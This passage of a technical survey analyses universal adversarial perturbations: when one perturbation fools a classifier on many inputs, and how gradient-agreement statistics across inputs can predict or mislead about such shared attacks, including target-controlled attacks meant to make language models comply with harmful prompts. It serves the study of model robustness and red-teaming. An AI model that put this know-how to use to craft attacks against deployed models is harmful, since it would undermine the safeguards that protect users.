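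The theorem assumes that any perturbation with a large enough component along a(x) changes the label of x. This holds if the boundary near x is flat or bends toward x. Let ε be the length of the longest fitted attack, and choose a threshold t between 0 and √L. The proof has three steps.

1. Let p be the share of inputs whose attack direction has a cosine of at least t with v, ignoring its sign. These inputs contribute at most 1 each to the average squared cosine, and the others contribute at most t² each. Hence L ≤ p + (1 − p)t².
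2. Rearranging this gives 1 − p ≤ (1 − L)/(1 − t²), which limits the share of inputs that v serves badly.
3. Stretch v to length ε/t. For every input counted in p, this step reaches at least (ε/t) · t = ε along the fitted attack, which is far enough to cross the boundary.

The share of inputs on which the stretched v fools the classifier is therefore at least the share for the fitted attacks minus (1 − L)/(1 − t²). The stretched v must be 1/t times as long as the longest fitted attack.

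With L = 0.9 and t = 0.5, the loss is at most 0.1/0.75, or about 0.13. If the fitted attacks work on 95% of inputs, a common direction works on at least about 82% at twice the length. With L = 0.3 and the same t, the loss could be as large as 0.93, which reduces the guarantee to about 2% of inputs. A smaller t, which means a longer perturbation, helps little because the bound on the loss never falls below 1 − L, here 0.7. But the theorem gives only a lower limit on the success rate, so a low L does not rule out an effective shared attack.

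Kamath and colleagues estimated v from the gradients of 64 ImageNet images. A step along v at 14% of the average image length fooled three standard networks on 28–38% of the validation images. A step at 4% fooled them on only 10–13%, little better than the 10% for random vectors of similar relative length on CaffeNet, though this comparison is rough because the networks and pixel scaling differ. Estimating v from 1,024 images gave about the same fooling rates, so the small sample was not the main problem. More likely, L is well below 1 in these networks, and no single direction summarizes their attack directions well.

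Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ignored the loss and looked for the perturbation that most disturbs one of the network's hidden layers, averaged over the sample. Their best perturbation, computed from 64 images, fooled VGG-19 on 60% of 50,000 images. Kamath and colleagues report 13% on the same network for their own perturbation, computed from the same number of images and at what they consider a comparable size. VGG-19 therefore had a widely shared weakness that the leading direction of the loss gradients largely missed.

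The success of this method also suggests that inputs can share a weakness partway through processing. The best perturbations came from early layers and resembled patterns of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that such patterns ruin the detection of low-level features, which the network needs to recognize every class. However, the strength of the disturbance did not reliably predict the fooling rate. In VGG-19, a layer with a singular value of 785 produced the perturbation with a 60% fooling rate, while a layer with a singular value of 3,064 produced one with a 52% rate.

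### A direction is not yet a perturbation

The proof by Kamath and colleagues does not account for the sign of the cosine. Some inputs may cross the boundary when the attacker adds v, and others only when the attacker subtracts it. The theorem therefore guarantees a direction that works on many inputs if the sign can vary between inputs, but a universal perturbation is a single vector with a fixed sign.

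Every input the theorem covers crosses the boundary with at least one of the two signs, so the better sign works on at least half of them. Using that sign for every input lowers the guaranteed fooling rate from 82% to 41% in the example with L = 0.9.

Reversing an attack direction leaves the product u(x)u(x)ᵀ unchanged, so M has the same eigenvalues whether two directions are identical or opposite. The same is true of the singular values of N. A few large singular values show that the normals lie along common lines, but they are not evidence that the gradients agree.

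A classifier with two classes and a straight boundary shows how far apart the two can be. It assigns label y = 1 or y = −1 according to the sign of w · x + b, where w is a fixed list of weights. With the standard logistic loss, the gradient for an input is

g = −y q w,

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. For every input in the class y = 1 the gradient points along −w, and for every input in the other class it points along w. The cosine between two inputs is therefore 1 if they belong to the same class and −1 if they don't. If the classes are equally large and the classifier is equally confident on both, the mean gradient is exactly zero.

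But L is 1, and a long enough step along w changes the label of every input if the attacker can choose the step's sign for each class. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to distinguish a universal direction from a universal vector. With balanced classes, a single vector can fool the classifier on only half of the inputs.

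Whether the inputs share a weakness depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. If the attack must be one fixed vector, half of the inputs share a weakness to it, and the other half need a different vector. If the attacker can choose whether to add or subtract the same vector for each input, all of the inputs share the weakness. In both cases, every input fails because the classifier relies on w, yet half of the possible pairs of inputs show the strongest possible gradient conflict. Gradient conflict therefore doesn't prove that inputs have separate weaknesses.

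When the gradients are exactly opposed, MGDA and PCGrad stay at the starting point. The mean gradient is also zero there, but the starting point minimizes the average loss along w. After a slight nudge to either side, following the mean gradient moves the perturbation further in the same direction until one class crosses the boundary.

Agreement, unlike a large L, does settle the sign. Let c be the average cosine between the attack directions of two inputs drawn independently. It equals the squared length of the mean attack direction. Repeating the proof with the mean direction in place of v, and keeping the signs, gives a loss of at most

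(1 − √c)/(1 − t), for t below √c.

With c = 0.81 and t = 0.5, a single vector with a fixed sign loses at most 20 percentage points compared with the fitted attacks. L is always at least c, but the linear classifier has L = 1 and c = 0. Strong agreement is therefore enough for a shared attack under the theorem's assumptions, but it remains open whether shared attacks on real networks require it.

### Flat and curved boundaries

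The 2017 paper compares two models of the decision boundary. In the flat model, the boundary near each input is treated as a plane. Suppose that every input is at distance 1 from the boundary and that the normals all lie in a subspace of m dimensions. A random unit vector from this subspace typically reaches about 1/√m along any one normal, so stretching it by a multiple of √m carries most inputs across. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) prove that some direction of length

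√(em)/δ

works on a share of at least 1 − δ of the inputs, with e ≈ 2.718 and the sign again free. Here correlated normals are sufficient for a universal direction.

For a linear classifier with ten classes, the normals are differences between ten lists of weights, so they span nine dimensions (m = 9). To cover 80% of inputs, the formula gives a length about 25 times the distance to the boundary, or 82 times when m = 100. In deep networks m is typically larger than the number of classes, and the bound becomes too large to explain why small perturbations work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the flat model only partly explains deep networks.

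The curved model also accounts for how the boundary bends, counting curvature as positive where it bends toward the input. A step at right angles to the normal never crosses a flat boundary, but it does cross one that bends toward the input.

Suppose a perturbation has two coordinates, s and h. It fools a classifier on input A when h + 0.04s² is above 1, and on input B when −h + 0.04s² is above 1. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradients of these expressions are (0, 1) for A and (0, −1) for B. They point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Yet the perturbations (5.1, 0) and (−5.1, 0) each fool the classifier on both inputs.

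The gradients still conflict where the shared attack succeeds. At s = 5, on the boundary for both inputs, they are (0.4, 1) and (0.4, −1), and their cosine is −0.72. One fixed vector works on both A and B, although the cosines alone would make their weaknesses seem opposite throughout the search. Unlike the linear classifier, this example needs no change of sign.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove a general version. Assume that there is a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary near almost every input has a curvature of at least κ along all but a share β of the directions. Then a single perturbation of length

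√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

works on at least 1 − δ − β of the inputs. The theorem puts no condition on the normals. With κ = 0.04, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the length is about 10 times the distance to the boundary, compared with 82 times in the flat model for the same m and δ.

They tested the assumption on LeNet, a small network, trained on 32-by-32-pixel photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Using 100 images, they computed the average matrix of second derivatives near the boundary, which describes the boundary's curvature, and kept the most positively curved directions. On held-out images, the boundary was also positively curved on average along random directions in the subspace spanned by these directions, as long as the subspace was small.

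Random vectors from the subspace then fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of held-out images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. The 2016 algorithm reached a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did not reach such rates. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that perturbations built by the 2016 algorithm lay along strongly curved directions, even though the algorithm does not compute curvature and most random directions were nearly flat.

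In these networks, shared curvature predicts a universal perturbation better than shared normals do. A gradient at the unmodified input contains no information about curvature, so a tester who compares only the initial gradients may miss the shared weakness. In the example with A and B, the common component along s is zero at the start and grows as the perturbation moves, so comparing gradients at several points along the search would reveal it.

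### How secure is the curvature explanation?

Some later work weakens the contrast between normals and curvature. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, applied singular value decomposition to perturbations fitted to single images, much as the 2016 analysis had. When they tested how well networks could classify images using only the leading directions, the results were similar to those for directions from the curvature method. Among the directions they studied, those with strong curvature near the starting point also had steep slopes over a wide interval around it. Fitted perturbations end at the boundary, some distance from the original image, and may reflect these slopes.

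First-order information may therefore reveal the shared directions if the tester collects it from many images and away from the starting point. Jetley and colleagues measured classification accuracy, whereas the 2017 comparison used fooling rates, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

The word "curvature" also needs qualifying, because many of these networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at edges, so their exact curvature is zero on each piece and undefined at the joins. As Jetley and colleagues explain, the reported values come from differences between gradients at nearby points, which describe a smoothed version of the boundary.

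In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious problem with earlier curvature formulas. They tested the formulas on spheres, where the correct curvature is known to be 1 divided by the radius. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, the correct value is 0.1, but a formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli published in 2019 was off by about 150,000. Paiton and colleagues allow that the earlier studies may have computed the right values for their particular cases.

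Using their own formula, Paiton and colleagues found that boundaries near images tend to have negative average curvature in networks not trained to resist attacks. This need not contradict the 2017 account, which concerns only a few directions shared by many images, because they averaged over all directions or over directions chosen separately for each image. They did confirm that curvature is associated with vulnerability. Networks trained on attacked images had boundaries that were flatter and further from the images.

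The LeNet experiment does not depend on the formula in the same way, because its random vectors fooled the network on most held-out images regardless of what the subspace measures. It is still uncertain whether positive curvature is the reason. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that a curved boundary is not necessarily easier to cross than a flat one, because only the distance to it matters. The link between curvature and vulnerability is an observed correlation in neural networks.

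For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, Paiton and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. Their main finding was that every image had more than 50 such directions, and that the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one to the next. A gradient points roughly toward the nearest part of the boundary, but the boundary is not much farther away in dozens of other directions. Two images whose shortest perturbations are perpendicular may still have one of these other directions in common.

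### One model, many universal perturbations

A network can also have many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) built five for GoogLeNet by changing only the order in which the algorithm processed the images. The cosine between any two was at most 0.1. This is low, but it could still be well above chance in so many dimensions, and the five look broadly similar.

These perturbations must work on many of the same images. A universal perturbation for GoogLeNet fooled it on about 79% of held-out images. If two perturbations each do this, at least 58% of the images must be vulnerable to both. Most inputs are therefore vulnerable to several nearly perpendicular attacks, each of which also works on most other inputs.

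This limits how much agreement a tester can expect. The squared cosines between one gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the more perpendicular weaknesses a model has, the lower the limit on a gradient's average alignment with them. If a network has 100 perpendicular universal perturbations, a gradient's average squared cosine with them is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.1. Two inputs that share two weaknesses may even have perpendicular gradients, because each gradient points toward a different weakness.

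Whether the five perturbations count as five weaknesses is debatable. On the 2017 account, they are more like five samples from one subspace of vulnerable directions. Two random vectors from a subspace of 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, and perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew at random from the curved subspace for CIFAR-10 had cosines below 0.1. The subspace is probably the better unit for measurement, since a tester could otherwise find a "new" shared weakness with every run of the search. A shared subspace would also explain why retraining a network against a few of these perturbations leaves it vulnerable to others.

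### Common labels and the features behind them

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) recorded which wrong label GoogLeNet most often gave to perturbed images of each class. The classes fell into separate groups, and within each group most classes moved to the same "dominant" label, even though the algorithm that computed the perturbation did not target these labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that the dominant labels occupy large regions of image space.

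Jetley and colleagues' more specific explanation is that networks associate particular directions in image space with particular classes. In one network, adding a faint diamond pattern to a photograph of a deer changed the label to "frog", and the same pattern worked largely regardless of the original image. The "frog" score rose as the researchers moved an image further in the pattern's direction, and the curve had nearly the same shape for most images. Other directions lowered a class's score for every image.

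The scores also rose in roughly the same way whether Jetley and colleagues added or subtracted the pattern. They suggest that networks trained on natural images learn to ignore the sign of contrast, since a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds. For such networks, a universal direction is nearly a universal perturbation, so halving the guarantee is too pessimistic. They note that networks trained on handwritten digits may be an exception, because the digits are always the same shade on the same background.

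The shared directions are the ones the networks use to classify ordinary images. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the components of the images along the most curved directions, the networks often retained much of their accuracy. The flattest directions contributed little. On this view, a universal perturbation adds a feature that the network relies on for every input, so suppressing the network's response to that feature would also reduce its accuracy.

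The dominant labels complicate the definition of gradient agreement, which requires more agreement than a common target output would produce. This is easy to check when the tester chose the target, but in the GoogLeNet experiment the common target came from the model. Many inputs moved toward the same label because the network responds strongly to one class's features, and that response is the weakness. Removing the label's effect from the cosines could also remove evidence of this weakness.

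### Data, architecture and newer models

In some simple networks, theorists can derive the shared direction from the training data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers data that vary in only some of the available dimensions. Every update to the first-layer weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so training never changes the parts of those weights that are perpendicular to the data. As a result, the network stays sensitive to changes that are absent from the training data. If there are enough unused dimensions, a single direction in them can flip the label of any data point, and only the length of the step depends on the input. This direction is not the gradient at the data point.

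*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) obtains a related result for data that form well-separated clusters. Training a two-layer ReLU network on such data produces a network that classifies new data correctly but fails under small perturbations, even though a robust two-layer ReLU network exists. The harmful perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so it also works on other inputs and on other networks trained on the same distribution.

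But the data alone do not determine whether a network is robust. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) use the same setting but replace the ReLU with a polynomial version, and the trained network is then both accurate and robust. So a weakness shared by every input may come from the combination of data and architecture, and comparing gradients within one network can't show which is responsible.

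Newer models that combine images and text also have universal perturbations. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and aims for a single perturbation that works across images, kinds of data, models and tasks. *LAMP* (2026) tests universal perturbations on models that answer questions about several images at once, and reports success rates of about 70% even with either of two defences in place. These results show that shared weaknesses persist in much larger models, but not whether common normals, curvature or something else causes them.

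*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible mechanism. In three open models that answer questions about images, the researchers found that attacks tend to push the internal representation toward directions that the model's weight matrices almost cancel, which weakens the information passed to later layers. The weights are the same for every image, so these directions are a plausible source of shared weaknesses. But the researchers fitted each attack to a single image, so their results don't show whether one perturbation would push many images the same way.

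The geometry is even less certain for language models. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that most of these findings come from images, where a small distance between two inputs has a clear meaning. They expect the findings to carry over to language only if distance also has a clear meaning in some representation of the text, such as the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words.

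## Measuring agreement and conflict across inputs

The agreement that makes a shared attack possible can be too small to detect in any single pair of inputs, so a tester has to summarize many gradients at once. The tester also needs to know what that summary would look like if the inputs shared no weakness.

### Inputs, activations and weights

Most measurements of gradient agreement in language models discussed below use gradients with respect to the model's weights, not the attack. A tester could also compute gradients with respect to the activations, the numbers a network computes for an input between its first and last layers.

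The linear classifier described earlier shows that two inputs can agree in one kind of gradient but not in another. With b fixed at zero, its gradient with respect to an image x is a multiple of the weights w, and its gradient with respect to w is the same multiple of x. If two images of the same class are perpendicular, their input gradients have a cosine of 1 and their weight gradients have a cosine of 0. The same perturbation can therefore change both predicted labels, even though a training step on one image leaves the other's score unchanged.

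Activation gradients can also agree across inputs when input gradients do not. Suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which receives a different input number and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise. The score is the sum of the two units. For the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the gradient of the score with respect to the hidden units is (1, 1) both times, but the gradients with respect to the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular.

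The statistics below work for all three kinds of gradient.

### What each statistic leaves out

Scale each of the n per-input gradients to length 1 and call the results u₁, …, uₙ. The mean pairwise cosine, c, is the average of uᵢ · uⱼ over all pairs of different inputs. It determines the squared length of the averaged unit gradient:

‖(u₁ + … + uₙ)/n‖² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

Expanding the square gives n dot products of a unit vector with itself, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) dot products of different vectors, which average c. Dividing the total by n² gives the right-hand side. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022) uses this squared length minus 1/n as its measure of "directional conflict", although higher values mean more agreement.

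The identity saves computation, because a tester with 1,000 inputs can keep one running sum instead of calculating 499,500 cosines. It also limits how negative the mean cosine, c, can be. A squared length is never below zero, so c is never below −1/(n − 1). This minimum is −1 for two gradients and about −0.01 for 100.

The share of conflicting pairs is the fraction of gradient pairs with a negative cosine. It does not measure how strong the conflicts are or whether they prevent a shared attack from improving. For example, three unit gradients whose pairwise cosines are all −0.4 conflict in every pair, yet a small step along their average raises all three losses.

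The top eigenvalue, L, measures how closely the gradients fit a single line, but not which way they point along it.

Three sets of 100 unit gradients illustrate the differences:

| Set of gradients | Mean cosine | Conflicting pairs | Top eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 point one way, 25 the opposite way | 0.24 | 38% | 1 | 0 |
| Four groups of 25, perpendicular to one another | 0.24 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
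| One common component, otherwise unrelated | 0.24 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.008 |

We might expect four unrelated tricks to produce the four perpendicular groups, and one flaw to produce the common component. The two cases have the same mean cosine, share of conflicting pairs and top eigenvalue, but they differ in the second eigenvalue and in the histogram of cosines. In the four groups, about a quarter of the cosines are 1 and the rest are 0, while with a common component they are all 0.24.

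None of these statistics depends on the lengths of the original gradients. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, define a measure called coherence that does:

α = ‖average of gᵢ‖² / average of ‖gᵢ‖².

It compares the progress from one shared step with the progress possible if each input had its own. Multiplied by n, it estimates how many inputs each input's gradient helps on average, including itself. This number is 1 if the gradients are all perpendicular and n if they are identical.

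Suppose 99 gradients of length 1 point the same way and one gradient of length 100 is perpendicular to them. The mean cosine is 0.98, which suggests almost complete agreement. But nα is only about 2, because the long gradient dominates the average. Reporting both numbers would make this imbalance visible.

Differences in gradient length may come from the loss function rather than the model. Mueller and colleagues measured how much squared gradient lengths varied across tasks in two collections of language tasks. Early in training, when the models had a separate output layer for each task, the lengths varied less in the collection where seven of eight tasks used the same loss than in the one that mixed several kinds of loss. The researchers suggest that the losses partly explain this difference.

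### What chance produces

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that this is because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near the equator, whichever direction is chosen as the north pole. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (2019) uses the central limit theorem to show that the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

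With d = 4,096, the cosine between two unrelated gradients has a standard deviation of about 0.016. Half of these cosines are negative and count as conflicts, so chance alone would produce a conflict rate of 50%.

Averaging over pairs makes much smaller effects detectable. According to *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010), the angles among a fixed number of random directions behave like independent normal variables as the dimension grows. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, so in 4,096 dimensions the chance variation in the mean cosine is 0.016/√4,950, or about 0.0002. A cosine of 0.002 in one pair is well within chance variation, but a mean cosine of 0.002 across all the pairs would be clear evidence of agreement.

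The reason is that common components add up while unrelated ones cancel. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) states this as a lemma about training gradients. In the CaffeNet example, a cosine of 0.025 with the universal perturbation was enough for a flat boundary. If each gradient has that cosine with a shared direction and is otherwise random, the common part of the average becomes as long as the random part at 1,600 inputs.

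The lowest cosine or dot product between any two gradients, which some studies report as gradient confusion, is a less reliable statistic. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) notes that gradient confusion is sensitive to the gradients' lengths. The minimum also tends to fall as the sample grows, even if the model doesn't change. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) works out how extreme the angles among random vectors become. Among 1,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest cosine would be about −0.07, more than four standard deviations below zero.

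However, real gradients spread unevenly over the available dimensions. If they occupy only 100 dimensions, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.016, and a cosine of 0.05 could easily arise by chance. To estimate the right baseline, one can randomly flip the sign of each gradient, recompute the mean cosine, and repeat this many times. The flips preserve the line each gradient lies on, and therefore the eigenvalues, but remove any consistent direction along those lines.

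### Conflict at the best shared attack

The most serious problem arises when a tester measures the gradients after the search has finished. If the attack has no size limit and has reached a maximum of the average loss, the average gradient is zero. Otherwise a small step along it would raise the average further. If the gradients also have equal lengths, their unit vectors sum to zero, and the identity for the averaged unit gradient gives

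0 = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c, so c = −1/(n − 1).

Once the search has finished, the mean cosine is at its lowest possible value, whether the attack works on every input or on none.

Suppose the loss of attack d on input i is 4 − ‖d − aᵢ‖², where aᵢ is the best attack for that input alone, and the attack succeeds when the loss is positive. For three inputs, let the points aᵢ form an equilateral triangle, each 1 unit from its center, and let the center be 10 units from the starting point. At the start, the gradients all point toward the triangle and the cosine between any two is above 0.98, but the attack fails on every input. The average loss is highest at the center, where the loss is 3 on every input, so the attack succeeds on all three. The gradients there are 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between any two is −0.5.

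If success instead required a loss above 3.5, the attack at the center would fail on all three inputs, even though the gradients would be the same. The cosines at the end of the search therefore contain no information about how many inputs the attack defeats.

The forced conflict is easy to overlook when there are many inputs. For 500 inputs, the mean cosine is −0.002, which looks like no relationship. But ten inputs at their own best attack would have a mean cosine of −0.11, so a tester comparing the two groups might conclude that the smaller one has more conflict when the difference comes only from group size.

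Comparing gradients between two topics is even riskier. Suppose a tester optimizes one attack on equal numbers of requests about two topics, then averages the gradients within each topic. At the maximum, the two averages must sum to zero, so their cosine is exactly −1 unless both are zero, no matter how well the attack works on both topics.

Using held-out inputs does not solve the problem. If the attack is also close to the best one for the whole distribution, the average gradient over that distribution is close to zero too. If all the gradients have the same length, the expected cosine between the gradients of two independently drawn inputs is then about zero, even if the attack works on both.

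When gradient lengths differ, the mean cosine can take other values at the maximum. Nine gradients of (1, 0) and one of (−9, 0) sum to zero, but their mean cosine is 0.6. Coherence is zero whenever the gradients sum to zero. Chatterjee and Zielinski point this out for a model that has finished training, when any step that helps some examples has to harm others.

Their measurements depended heavily on the stage of training. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet and estimated nα for 50,000 images throughout training. It started near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few passes through the data, and returned to about 1 by the end, even though the images and the network's design stayed the same. Mueller and colleagues also found that the cosines between task gradients fell as training went on. Both results concern weights, but the argument about the average gradient applies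 to any search for a maximum.

### Size limits and discrete searches

Real attacks usually have a size limit, and the best attack is often right at that limit, where the average gradient need not be zero. If the limit is on the ordinary length of d, the average gradient at the best attack points in the direction of d, because any sideways component would allow further progress. The gradients therefore share a component along d, which can make their mean cosine positive.

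In the triangle example, a size limit of 5 stops the search halfway to the center. The gradients there still agree, with cosines above 0.92, but the attack fails on all three inputs. Raising the limit to 10 lets the attack succeed on all of them, even though the gradients now conflict, with cosines of −0.5. A tester who used the cosines to predict whether the shared attack works would be wrong at both limits.

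Subtracting the outward component from each gradient leaves vectors that sum to zero, so they are again forced to conflict in the directions in which the attack can still move. A tester can report the statistics with and without the outward component. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the average gradient can be nonzero only at pixels that have reached the limit.

Attacks on text replace whole words or word fragments, so the search stops when none of the replacements it has tried raises the average loss. The gradients describe small continuous changes, so they need not sum to zero then, and their mean cosine is not fixed. There is still a trade-off between inputs, because any tried replacement that raises the loss on some inputs must lower it by at least as much in total on the others. Otherwise the search would have accepted it. To measure conflict over the replacements the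 search can make, a tester would have to record how each one changes the loss on each input.

The best direct evidence about timing comes from attacks on images. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng et al., 2021) studies a single pattern of pixels meant to make a network perform a task it was not trained for, such as recognizing Arabic digits when it was trained on handwritten Chinese ones. The pattern is the same for every image and has a size limit, so the problem closely resembles a search for a universal perturbation.

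Alignment is the size of the average gradient divided by the average size of the individual gradients, where size means the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Before the search, alignment was about 92% for two networks trained on Chinese digits, far higher than for any of the other twelve combinations of network and task. But by the end it had fallen to about 5%, and the finished patterns achieved only 22% and 19% accuracy on Arabic digits, where guessing would give about 10%. In the four cases where accuracy exceeded 90%, the final alignment was between 19% and 21%.

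Across all fourteen cases, final alignment had a 0.98 correlation with accuracy, but the correlation for initial alignment was not statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues explain that the unmodified images mostly received the same few labels, so their initial gradients were not very informative.

This correlation is compatible with the claim that final gradients don't indicate success, because that claim assumed no size limit, and a limit allows the average gradient to remain large. The correlation compares whole tasks, not inputs within a task, and the researchers could calculate it only after finding the attacks. It supports measuring alignment late in a search with a size limit, but it does not show that alignment predicts which inputs a new attack will defeat.

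Their measure also differs from the cosine. The gradients (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0 but an alignment of 100%. This makes sense when each pixel has its own limit, because the attack can change the first pixel for one image and the third for the other, both by the full amount allowed. This alignment measures how well one allowed perturbation can work on all the inputs, which is closer to the attacker's problem, but high alignment is not evidence that the inputs share a direction.

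Any report of gradient agreement should state when in the search the tester measured it, the size limit, and the share of inputs the attack had defeated by then. Measuring at several points is better than measuring at one.

### Inputs with almost no gradient

Some inputs contribute almost nothing to the average gradient, and the loss determines which ones. If the attacker maximizes the log-probability of a chosen output, an input's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the current probability of that output. As p rises from 50% to 99.9%, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.001. Inputs on which the attack already succeeds therefore tend to add little to the average, an effect called saturation.

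The pattern reverses when the attacker tries to make the correct label less likely. The gradient then contains the probability of a wrong label, which is close to zero while the classifier is confidently correct and close to one after the attack succeeds. This fits what Bui and colleagues found, that images that already fooled the classifier had much longer gradients than the others.

Chatterjee and Zielinski calculate how saturation affects coherence. If a share p of the gradients has coherence α and the rest are zero, the coherence of the whole set is pα. Coherence therefore falls as an attack succeeds on more inputs, even if the remaining gradients agree as strongly as before.

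Cosines have a different problem, because they give a tiny gradient as much weight as a large one. Suppose an attack has defeated 90 of 100 inputs. The gradients for those 90 are now mostly numerical noise, and the other ten gradients are identical. Only 45 of the 4,950 pairs involve two of these ten, so the mean cosine is about 0.01. The coherence multiplied by n is about 10. You can't tell from either number that one attack has already defeated 90% of the inputs.

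A tester can avoid some of this confusion by reporting the statistics and gradient lengths separately for defeated and undefeated inputs. If a gradient is exactly zero, as it is once the loss exceeds the cap used by Shafahi and colleagues, its cosine is undefined, and the tester must report how many such inputs they left out.

### Agreement caused by a common target

Attacks on language models often aim for the same output on every prompt. Some changes to the attack may make that output more likely after almost any text, including a harmless request. Each prompt's gradient then contains the same component, even if the prompts share no weakness.

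Write each gradient as gᵢ = t + sᵢ, where t comes from the common target and sᵢ is specific to the prompt. If the sᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to t and to one another, the cosine between any two gradients is

‖t‖² / (1 + ‖t‖²).

When the target component of each gradient is as long as the prompt-specific component, the cosine between two gradients is 0.5. This is far above what random vectors would give, but it is not evidence that the model fails on these prompts for the same reason.

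Training provides an analogy. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a language model on mathematics, science, logic and programming in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate expert responses. In the reinforcement learning method they studied, the model writes several responses to each prompt. The training program weights each response according to how its score compares with the group's average, and the weights add up to zero.

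Let Sₖ be the gradient of the log-probability of response k, let Aₖ be its weight, and let S̄ be the average of the Sₖ for that prompt. Because the weights sum to zero,

Σ AₖSₖ = Σ Aₖ(Sₖ − S̄).

The subtraction therefore removes from the update any component that all responses to a prompt share. Using 200 samples per task, Zhu and colleagues found cosines between tasks of roughly 0.1 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.001 for reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference partly to this subtraction.

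The comparison does not isolate the effect, because the responses also came from different sources, an expert in one case and the model itself in the other. It also concerns gradients with respect to weights, but the algebra applies to any gradients. It shows how a component common to many outputs can create similarity that disappears when that component is subtracted.

Two controls would help a tester separate the effect of a shared target from that of a shared weakness. One is to compute gradients for harmless prompts with the same target. If harmful prompts agree with harmless ones as much as with one another, the target probably explains the agreement. The other is to give some prompts different targets. Any agreement between prompts with different targets can't come from the wording of a single target.

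Suppose the gradients of harmful prompts that share a target have a mean cosine of 0.50. If the mean is 0.45 between harmful and harmless prompts and 0.06 among harmful prompts with different targets, nearly all the agreement comes from the target. If these two control values are instead 0.10 and 0.40, the harmful prompts share something that harmless prompts lack and that the target's wording doesn't explain.

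*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar comparison of weight gradients to detect unsafe prompts. It paired every prompt with the same one-word compliant reply. It then divided the weights of Llama 2, an open language model, into about 2.5 million slices and looked for those whose gradients were similar among unsafe prompts but not between unsafe and safe ones. The search used only two prompts of each kind, so some slices would pass by chance, but the selected slices also distinguished new prompts. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, the detector's average precision was 0.936, where 1 is perfect and random scores would give about 0.44.

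The reply can't explain this difference, because it was the same for safe and unsafe prompts. The result suggests that the weight gradients of unsafe prompts have something in common, but this could come from the prompts' subject matter or the model's tendency to refuse them, neither of which is a weakness to a particular attack.

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) is a partial precedent for varied targets. For each prompt, it computes gradients with a compliant reply and with a refusing reply, then compares each with reference gradients. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) discards the sign of the similarity, on the grounds that ordinary cosines have a "directional bias". Discarding the sign may help a detector, but a tester needs it to know whether one fixed attack can work on many prompts.

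Harmless prompts can be a poor control if the model is already likely to comply with them. The gradient is then small, and its direction may be mostly noise. If so, its cosine similarity with the gradients from harmful prompts would be low for a reason unrelated to shared weaknesses. Harmless prompts make a better control if the target reply is about as unlikely for them as for the harmful prompts.

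The controls can also remove too much. If a model tends to continue any response that opens compliantly, that tendency may be the shared weakness, and it would produce the common target component. The same problem arose with the dominant labels in image classifiers. A tester should therefore report the agreement before and after subtracting the target's effect.

### How many inputs are enough?

For a fixed model, attack and target, the gradient on one prompt is exact, apart from rounding. Sampling error arises when a tester uses a limited number of prompts to estimate the average gradient for a topic or a distribution of prompts.

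Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, measured this error for a model that answers questions about images. For each of 100 tasks, they compared the average weight gradient from a small sample with a reference based on 1,000 examples:

| Examples in the sample | Mean cosine with the reference |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.94 |

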